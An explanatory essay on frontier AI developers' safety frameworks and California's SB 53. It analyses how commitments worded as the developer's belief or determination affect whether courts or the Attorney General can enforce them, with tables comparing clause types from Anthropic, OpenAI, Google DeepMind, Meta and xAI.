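# AI safety commitments phrased as the developer's reasonable belief, and whether anyone can enforce them

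## What these commitments are and why their wording matters

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about when they will hold a model back. The promises concern severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Many of them depend on the company's own opinion, because the developer undertakes to release a model only if it judges, determines or reasonably believes that its safeguards are good enough. Whether anyone outside the company can enforce such a promise is still an unsettled legal question.

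A developer might promise that "we will not deploy unless the risk is below X", where X is a stated level and deploying means making the model available for use. Or it might promise that "we will not deploy unless we reasonably believe the risk is adequately mitigated". These usually have the same effect, but they differ when the developer is wrong about the risk or reached its opinion badly.

Suppose the developer tests a model thoroughly, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and the risk is in truth above X. The developer has broken the factual promise, however careful it was, and has kept the promise about belief. Now suppose the leadership reads a test report, concludes that the safeguards do not work and releases the model anyway, and the report later turns out to be wrong. The factual promise survives by luck. The developer broke the promise about belief on the day of release, even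 if nobody ever comes to harm. Taking out the word "reasonably" gives a third version, which differs again:

| What happened | "unless the risk is below X" | "unless we believe the risk is adequately mitigated" | "unless we reasonably believe the risk is adequately mitigated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests, honest confidence, risk in fact above X | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Developer privately thinks the safeguards fail, risk in fact below X | Kept | Broken | Broken |
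| Hardly any tests, honest confidence, risk in fact above X | Broken | Kept | Probably broken |
| Hardly any tests, honest confidence, risk in fact below X | Kept | Kept | Probably broken |

The wording also affects what evidence someone needs to show a breach. For the factual promise they need evidence about the model, but for either belief promise they need evidence of who at the company knew what and when, most of which is in the company's own files.

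The second of the original two versions also drops the number, and "adequately" is vague no matter who does the judging. A developer could make either change without the other, by writing "unless we believe the risk is below X" or "unless the risk is adequately mitigated". Complaints about soft wording in AI policies often treat reliance on the developer's belief and vagueness about the standard as one fault, though each needs a different fix.

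### Frameworks, thresholds and mitigations

These promises usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Companies give these documents different titles, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", but the core is much the same. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, summarizes it this way: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place or delay the model.

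The "if" half is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger protections. The developer decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches that level. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, or guarding its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can undo the refusal training.

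The primer's worked example is about weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the threshold when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing one. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

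In practice, developers apply two thresholds in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the first as a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. A model that crosses it must then meet an acceptable-deployment threshold, which requires that safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. The developer's judgment matters most at this second threshold, because no instrument can measure the remaining risk. The Forum says developers have to assess it by combining what the model can do, how well they expect the safeguards to work, and how resilient society is.

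There is a case for belief wording, because a company cannot directly check a promise that "the risk is below X". Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model crosses the threshold in the Carnegie example, because it would involve novices making and releasing real weapons. Developers instead use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology, and infer from the results. A model that looks weak in these tests may also do better with other prompts or tools. "We believe, on the evidence we have, that the risk is below X" is therefore closer to what the company knows.

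A company that wants to avoid a firm commitment can also phrase its promise in terms of what it reasonably believes, and from outside it looks the same as a company that uses this wording in good faith.

### From company policies to documents that laws refer to

The idea of a responsible scaling policy dates from September 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Such a policy was to state what level of capability a developer could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether the developer was doing what it had said. It said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

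METR's template already had a belief clause, meant to address the worry that cautious companies would stop while reckless ones carried on. METR suggested that developers might in some scenarios continue "if they believe" that the risks from other companies' progress are unacceptably high and they have exhausted other ways of preventing them. A company relying on this clause was to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

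Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy on 19 September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own later that year. The UK government included the same elements in a paper on emerging safety processes: thresholds set in advance, specific mitigations for each threshold, and readiness to pause if those mitigations are missing.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out their commitments and uses both kinds of wording in one paragraph. Companies are to continue development and deployment only if "they assess that residual risks" will remain under their thresholds. In the most serious cases, they commit not to develop or deploy at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The first condition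 depends on the company's own assessment, while the second depends, on its face, on whether sufficient mitigation is possible. When the UK government announced the deal, it quoted the more impressive promise, not to develop or deploy at all. The commitments also state that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, without naming who should make that assessment.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

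By then legislators had begun to build on the documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as a change from self-regulation to statutory duties with penalties. The law firm Davis Polk reports that New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, will require the largest developers to publish frameworks and follow them from January 2027.

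When a statute orders a company to comply with its own safety framework, the company's legal duty depends on the framework's wording. If the framework says "we will release the model only if the risk is below X", the law requires the risk to be below X before release. If it says "only if we determine that the risk is acceptable", the law, at least on a literal reading, requires only that the company make that determination. The company's drafters therefore wrote much of the rule that the legislature's penalty enforces, sometimes years earlier and with no statute in mind.

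### Three questions that people run together

People say a commitment has no force because it is only voluntary, because nobody can sue over it, or because the developer stated only what it believed. They often give these reasons together, but each concerns a different question, and a challenger has to overcome all three.

A safety commitment on a company's website is not automatically a contract, and the Seoul signatories called their commitments voluntary. Developers can also change the text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of company commitments. In the best-known instance, Anthropic in 2026 removed its promise to pause unilaterally. A statute such as SB 53 can make an otherwise non-binding promise binding, and in some circumstances so can the law on misleading statements to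 customers or investors.

**Can anyone bring a claim?** Only a person or body with standing, the legal right to bring a claim, can enforce a binding promise in court. If a caterer fails to turn up at a wedding, the couple can sue but a guest generally cannot. Whoever has standing must also find out that the promise was broken. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, correctly points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law holds companies to their commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The paper argues that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

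In two lawsuits from November 2026, plaintiffs are trying to enforce such commitments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Four advocacy organisations sued five developers in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Both suits rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

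Belief wording matters most for how closely a court would examine the developer's judgment. This question also requires the most terminology.

A subjective standard requires only that someone honestly held a belief. A father who promises not to let his children swim unless he thinks the sea is safe has kept his word if he did think so, even if he could see a storm coming. An objective standard requires that a reasonable person with the same information could have thought so. The father fails that test, because a sensible parent who saw the storm would have kept the children on the beach. A stricter objective standard requires that the sea was in fact safe. Good faith means honesty in holding a belief or using a power, sometimes with a duty of fair dealing added. A diner who notices the price of a good meal and then sends it back, claiming not to like it, is not acting in good faith.

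The standard of review is how closely a court examines someone else's decision. A video referee who may overturn only clear and obvious errors applies a looser standard than one who decides afresh. Deference is a court's willingness to let another body's decision stand even when the court might have decided differently. Courts developed much of this vocabulary for reviewing officials and lower courts, and it is not obvious that they would defer as much to a private company.

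The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and a party that has this duty and fails to meet it loses on that point. If a landlord must prove that the tenant cracked a window and cannot, the tenant does not pay. When a commitment is worded as the developer's belief, the burden of proof may matter more than anything else on the list, because the challenger usually has to prove what happened inside a company that holds nearly all the documents.

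The questions overlap somewhat. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when it leaves the promisor free to do as it likes ("I will pay you if I feel like it"), and an illusory promise does not bind. If a commitment's wording is loose enough, a claim can therefore fail before any court considers the developer's reasons. Still, it helps to identify which question an argument about a commitment answers. For example, a rule that only a public prosecutor may sue does not determine whether the prosecutor would win.

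### Two answers

One view is that a promise worded in terms of the developer's belief can't be challenged, because the developer said it would act on its own judgment and did so.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than for holding it to account, and that discretionary language limits what anyone can enforce. They also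 observed that what counts as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The developer's opinion of that risk may therefore be the only one available at release.

The scoring is good evidence about the documents but weaker evidence about the law, because the SaferAI researchers were grading texts, not predicting how a judge would treat them. Courts routinely deal with opinions and discretion.

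The rival answer is that the word "reasonable" gives a court something to enforce. On this view, when a developer writes "we reasonably believe", a court can compare that belief with what a sensible developer would have concluded from the same test results, without measuring the risk itself. A company that skipped its tests or ignored its own safety staff could therefore lose even if it sincerely believed what it wrote.

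This answer is weaker for frontier AI, because a court judging a driver or a surgeon can draw on a long record of competent practice, while frontier AI has about three years of published frameworks. Bengio and colleagues find that these frameworks vary substantially in scope and thresholds and mostly lack numerical limits on risk. If competent developers disagree about what counts as enough, many beliefs will pass as reasonable. The answer also depends on the framework using the word "reasonable". Where it says only "we determine" or "we assess", a challenger must first persuade the court that the law implies some requirement of reasonableness or honesty.

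## How to read the clause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so anyone testing a developer's promise must first find the version in force on the day of the disputed decision. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as current. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, but the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists 2025 versions from September for Google DeepMind, July for Meta and August for xAI. Later editions may have replaced those, so a quotation from any of them needs its date.

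### Six questions to ask of the text

1. Who decides? "We" might mean the board, the chief executive or a team of engineers, and someone who has to prove what the developer believed needs to know whose belief counts. A revision can remove this information. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils, Stelling and colleagues found, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".
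2. What must they believe? The belief might be that a risk is below some level, that an assessment is adequate, or that the benefits justify the risk. A company can sincerely hold one of these beliefs without the others.
3. Must the belief be reasonable? "Determine", "conclude", "judge" and "deem" require, on their face, only an honest opinion. "Reasonably" requires more, and so does a demand for "clear evidence".
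4. By whose lights? A release can look sensible to a company under commercial pressure and careless to an independent safety researcher, so it matters which of them the clause takes as its yardstick.
5. On what evidence? Some clauses name a test or a report that the decision-makers must have in front of them. Where a clause names nothing, a company that looked at very little may still have kept to the words.
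6. Who may overrule the decision? Many people may comment on a release without having any power to stop it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership may decide without it, but the board may reverse what the leadership decides.

Drafters often put a testable condition inside a statement of the developer's belief. For example, a company might promise to release a model only "if we determine that fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds". The company meets this condition if it determines that the rate is that low, even if it is wrong. A quick check is to remove the words of belief and read what remains. Here, what remains is a claim that someone could test, so a challenger could at least compare the company's belief with the facts. Doing the same to "if we determine that it is appropriate" leaves nothing to test.

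### Five types of wording

A clause falls into one of five types, depending on the answers about reasonableness and viewpoint. The table lists the types from weakest to strongest. The Anthropic quotations are from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The others are from 2025 texts, as Stelling and colleagues quote them.

| Type | Example | What a challenger would have to show |
|---|---|---|
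| Sole discretion | xAI, August 2025: if risks are serious enough it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | That some rule outside the text limits the choice |
| Honest belief | Anthropic, July 2026: a model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" | That the company's real opinion was different |
| Reasonable belief | Anthropic, July 2026: it will discuss whether some past decisions "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information" | That no sensible developer with the same information could have held the belief |
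| A reasonable outsider's view | Anthropic, July 2026: omitting what "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" | That a competent outsider would have seen it differently |
| External fact or measured result | OpenAI, April 2025: an improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | That the fact or measurement was otherwise, whatever anyone believed |

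The labels fit individual clauses better than whole companies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, but it also makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Defenders and critics of the framework can therefore both quote it accurately to support their view.

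A single word can move a clause down the table. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". Google DeepMind similarly weakened its commitment on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It had promised to update them through further testing, but now they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its policy does not cover also belongs under sole discretion, because a company can consider pausing, decide against it, and still have kept the commitment.

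With honest-belief wording, a duty may start only when the company reaches a conclusion. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra "may meet" the critical threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said "We now believe Astra meets" that threshold, and that the model needed stronger safeguards. Further testing is a good reason for such a gap. But a company could also keep gathering evidence to put off an expensive safeguard, and a clause that depends on the company's conclusion sets no limit on how long it takes to reach one.

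Reasonable-belief wording is hard to find, and the phrase "reasonably believe" appears nowhere in Anthropic's version 3.4. The example in the table covers decisions to use a new model internally between two published reports. It requires Anthropic only to discuss afterwards whether those decisions look reasonable, and does not make reasonableness a condition of taking them. It is stricter than an ordinary reasonableness test in one respect, because Anthropic must take account of what it learned later.

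Even clauses of the strongest type can be vague. Google DeepMind used to define one research threshold as acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Meta's threshold doesn't mention what Meta believes, but it applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", so a model falls below it once a rival's model can do the same thing. xAI gives figures of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such an event it would accept.

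The table orders the clauses only by whose view counts. A precise clause about honest belief can be easier to challenge than a vague clause about facts.

### Anthropic's "ultimate determination"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a summary that describes a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". As worded, this is a promise about an external fact, though there was no agreed definition of "acceptable". Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals set the pace of development.

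Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and collect internal criticism. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

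The clause requires an honest belief at most, because it sets no standard for "adequacy" and does not require the determination to be reasonable. A challenger knows which two decision-makers' opinions count, although the policy has no rule for disagreements between them. It is also fairly clear what evidence they must have: the report, the internal feedback and any available outside feedback.

Ordinarily, nobody has a stated power to overrule the two people who make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, learn of it afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic wrote this exception without "we determine" or "in our judgment", so someone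 who read a Risk Report full of comparisons with competitors could argue that board approval was compulsory, whatever the chief executive thought.

In each report, Anthropic undertakes to explain "whether, and if so why, we believe the identified risks are justified" by the benefits. If the decision-makers did not believe the risks were justified, Anthropic could satisfy that sentence by saying so in the report, and the sentence would not forbid the release.

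The explicit promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions and delay until it can. It judges their precautions "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts". This standard requires somewhat more than honesty, because a company that made no effort to find out would fall short even if it sincerely believed it was keeping up.

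Some promises about safeguards are firmer. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the screening system it already had. Engineers could run the old and new filters against the same attacks, so compliance with this clause can almost be measured. Anthropic also promises that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy departures. It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking that promise if it reports the change, though it also writes that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

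The policy is most exact about procedure. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, the information in it must be no more than 30 days old at publication, and Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. An outsider with access to the records could check whether Anthropic met these requirements without knowing anything about biology or computer security.

### The reasonable researcher and the insiders

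Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". Under Anthropic's definition, a report is significantly redacted if the redactions leave out information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. An independent expert could give evidence on whether a report meets that definition.

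The next sentence again refers to insiders' judgment. A report "shall be deemed significantly redacted if, in the judgment of" the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust, it fits the definition. Anthropic could argue that only these four can apply the test, so no review is due unless one of them thinks the redactions are significant. A challenger could answer that the sentence uses "if", not "only if". On that reading, each of the four can quickly trigger a review, but a report that fits the definition must be reviewed even if none of them does so.

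The text supports both readings. Anthropic's gives the sentence an obvious purpose, while the challenger's explains why the term is defined by what an outsider would think. Even on Anthropic's reading, one vote is enough, and it can come from the trust. But the policy also gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so inside the company, the person whose judgment is in question may also choose between the readings.

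The trust can request a review even when the two conditions are not met, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential information, but they cannot stop a release. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's.

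In a separate check roughly once a year, a third party assesses whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer should notice if the chief executive and the officer approved a report without seeing the internal feedback, but would have no procedural failure to record if they read everything and reached an absurd conclusion.

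Much of the evidence about a determination still comes from the company that made it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". OpenAI has begun to let outsiders assess its models on site. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, evaluate the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

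### A number inside a belief

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more quantitative than most, but it still depends on the company's judgment. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine that" its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example, the computing power behind a model triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress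 at double the rate multiplies it by about 81 in one year, not by 18.

Judging whether a model had crossed the research threshold was already difficult under Anthropic's previous policy. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, and added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since revised the definition more than once. Under the July version, a dramatic speedup from AI tools does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so the answer could depend on when the decision is made.

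The August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

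If the clause referred to an external fact, the gap between 1.97 and 2 could decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. As written, the company's own determination decides it. Requiring that determination to be reasonable would probably not have changed the result here, because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. The requirement would have mattered more if everyone outside Anthropic had disagreed with the company.

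Anthropic later changed its answer. In a share-sale filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card (the capabilities and safety document released with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory. The word "expect" lets Anthropic act without waiting for slow-moving measurements, which is sensible for a safety rule, but it also makes the determination depend on forecasts. The filing does not identify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic kept some forecasts of their performance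 out of METR's published assessment.

The two statements leave a gap in the duty to obtain outside review. That duty applies when a report covers a highly capable model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it" crosses the research threshold. A company that meets the threshold because of what it expects to happen may not yet have such a model, so the duty may not apply. But Anthropic writes that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models, and its plans for this stage include Risk Reports "subject to external review". The next Risk Report should show which reading Anthropic adopts.

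### The frameworks written for legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document with regulators in mind. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

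The two documents do not cover the same risks. The compliance framework deals with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The thresholds in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A reader looking for a promise about hacking would therefore need the compliance framework. Automated research is not among the risks Anthropic listed when it announced that framework. Even a shared term may differ in meaning, because the Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and leaves the statutory definitions to Anthropic's compliance documents.

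OpenAI divided its commitments in a similar way on 28 May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required by the European Union's code of practice. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

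Before relying on a demanding clause, a reader should therefore check whether it is in the voluntary document or the legal one, since the law may bind the company to only one of them. Companies have an incentive to put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary document and the minimum in the legal one. A voluntary clause can still help interpret the legal document, for instance by showing what the company regarded as good practice at the time.

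### What the 65-criteria scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks published by 2025 against 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 per cent (no mention) through 25 (partly addressed) to 100 (exemplary). One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider", although on some criteria a company could earn credit for outside audits instead.

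Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33. The Emirati company G42 followed with 24, then Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20 and xAI with 16. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. When the researchers combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the result was 54 per cent, so every company could have borrowed stronger clauses from its peers.

The detailed scores show that the frameworks' wording is weakest on what result would have to stop a company from going ahead with a model, and much better on who decides. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they make that decision. None scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). One explanation the researchers suggest is that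 companies can copy governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas nobody may yet have worked out good methods for measuring some AI risks. If so, some of the wording is vague because the drafters did not know how to measure the risks, and tougher drafting alone would not fix it.

Some of the marks have little to do with whether anyone could challenge a decision to release a model. Amazon earned its highest marks for nearly three pages on security, detailed enough to specify encryption standards. The study also measures only whether a commitment is present, so a company that set its danger threshold far too high could still score well for having one. It doesn't measure whether companies keep their commitments, either. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

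Other assessors might reasonably give different marks. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of company behaviour, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas their scores in this study are almost equal. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the researchers disclose this connection. Anthropic's score, the highest in the study, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company did not write to comply with SB 53 and has since rewritten. The researchers assessed that policy instead of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because they considered it more comprehensive.

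## Who can enforce the commitment

California's Attorney General has the clearest power in the United States to enforce a safety framework, under SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

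Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

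### What SB 53 makes binding

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its mitigations, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could apparently write that its chief executive decides whether mitigations are adequate.

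Lawmakers in California and New York had considered setting a standard for acceptable risk themselves. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a similar ban in New York's original bill. Under such a rule, a prosecutor could have asked a court to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable, whatever the developer believed. Under SB 53, the prosecutor must first show that the developer broke a promise in its framework.

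Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a serious safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General may sue to collect it. Employees responsible for managing safety risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a breach, but SB 53 gives them no claim over the breach itself.

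A developer can change the framework it has to follow. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, but the statute does not require advance notice. A developer could therefore loosen a clause, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so an unpublished revision cannot excuse the release, and a court would have to decide which version applied.

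### An exemption for statements, and how it gets into frameworks

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. Such a statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances".

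Legislators added this exemption to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For the same reason, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The exemption starts with "This subdivision", so it applies only to the subdivision it is in, which covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in another subdivision, and neither that duty nor the penalty section excuses an honest or reasonable mistake. A developer that breaks a factual promise in its framework therefore has no good-faith defence under the statute.

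Suppose a company's tests suggest that fewer than one attack in a hundred gets past its safeguards. It releases the model, sincerely believing this, and three in a hundred turn out to succeed. SB 53 would probably treat the error as follows:

| What the company published | Wrong after careful tests | Wrong after hardly any tests |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: "we will release only if fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds" | Violation | Violation |
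| Framework: "only if we reasonably believe that fewer than one in a hundred succeeds" | No violation | Probably a violation |
| Framework: "only if we determine that fewer than one in a hundred succeeds" | No violation | Probably no violation |
| Public statement: "fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds" | Exempt | Not exempt |

When the company writes "we reasonably believe" into its framework, it gives its commitments a defence that the legislature provided only for statements. If it writes "we determine" instead, the defence is wider than any the legislature provided, because the company only has to be honest.

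Belief wording probably also shifts the burden of proof. In California, whoever relies on an exemption in a statute normally has to prove that it applies, so a developer defending a false statement would have to show that it made the statement honestly and with good reason. If the framework instead makes the commitment itself depend on the developer's belief, then to prove a violation the Attorney General has to prove that the developer did not hold that belief or did not hold it reasonably.

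The Attorney General could ask a court to read "determine" as "reasonably determine". SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, and its findings mention the need for developers to take "due care". The developer would reply that legislators wrote "reasonable" into the exemption and left it out of the duty to comply, a year after the governor vetoed a bill with a general reasonableness rule. On the text alone, the developer has the better argument, but that argument would not help a company that never made the determination or only pretended to make it.

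The ban on misleading statements gives the Attorney General a way around this. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. If a summary is materially false, the developer keeps the exemption only if the statement was reasonable, even if the framework required only an honest determination. An Attorney General who cannot challenge the release decision may still be able to challenge the company's published explanation of it. But a careful company will phrase the explanation as opinion too, and the Attorney General must then first show that the opinion was false or misleading, a problem that also arises in securities cases.

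### Whether SB 53 covers a separate voluntary policy

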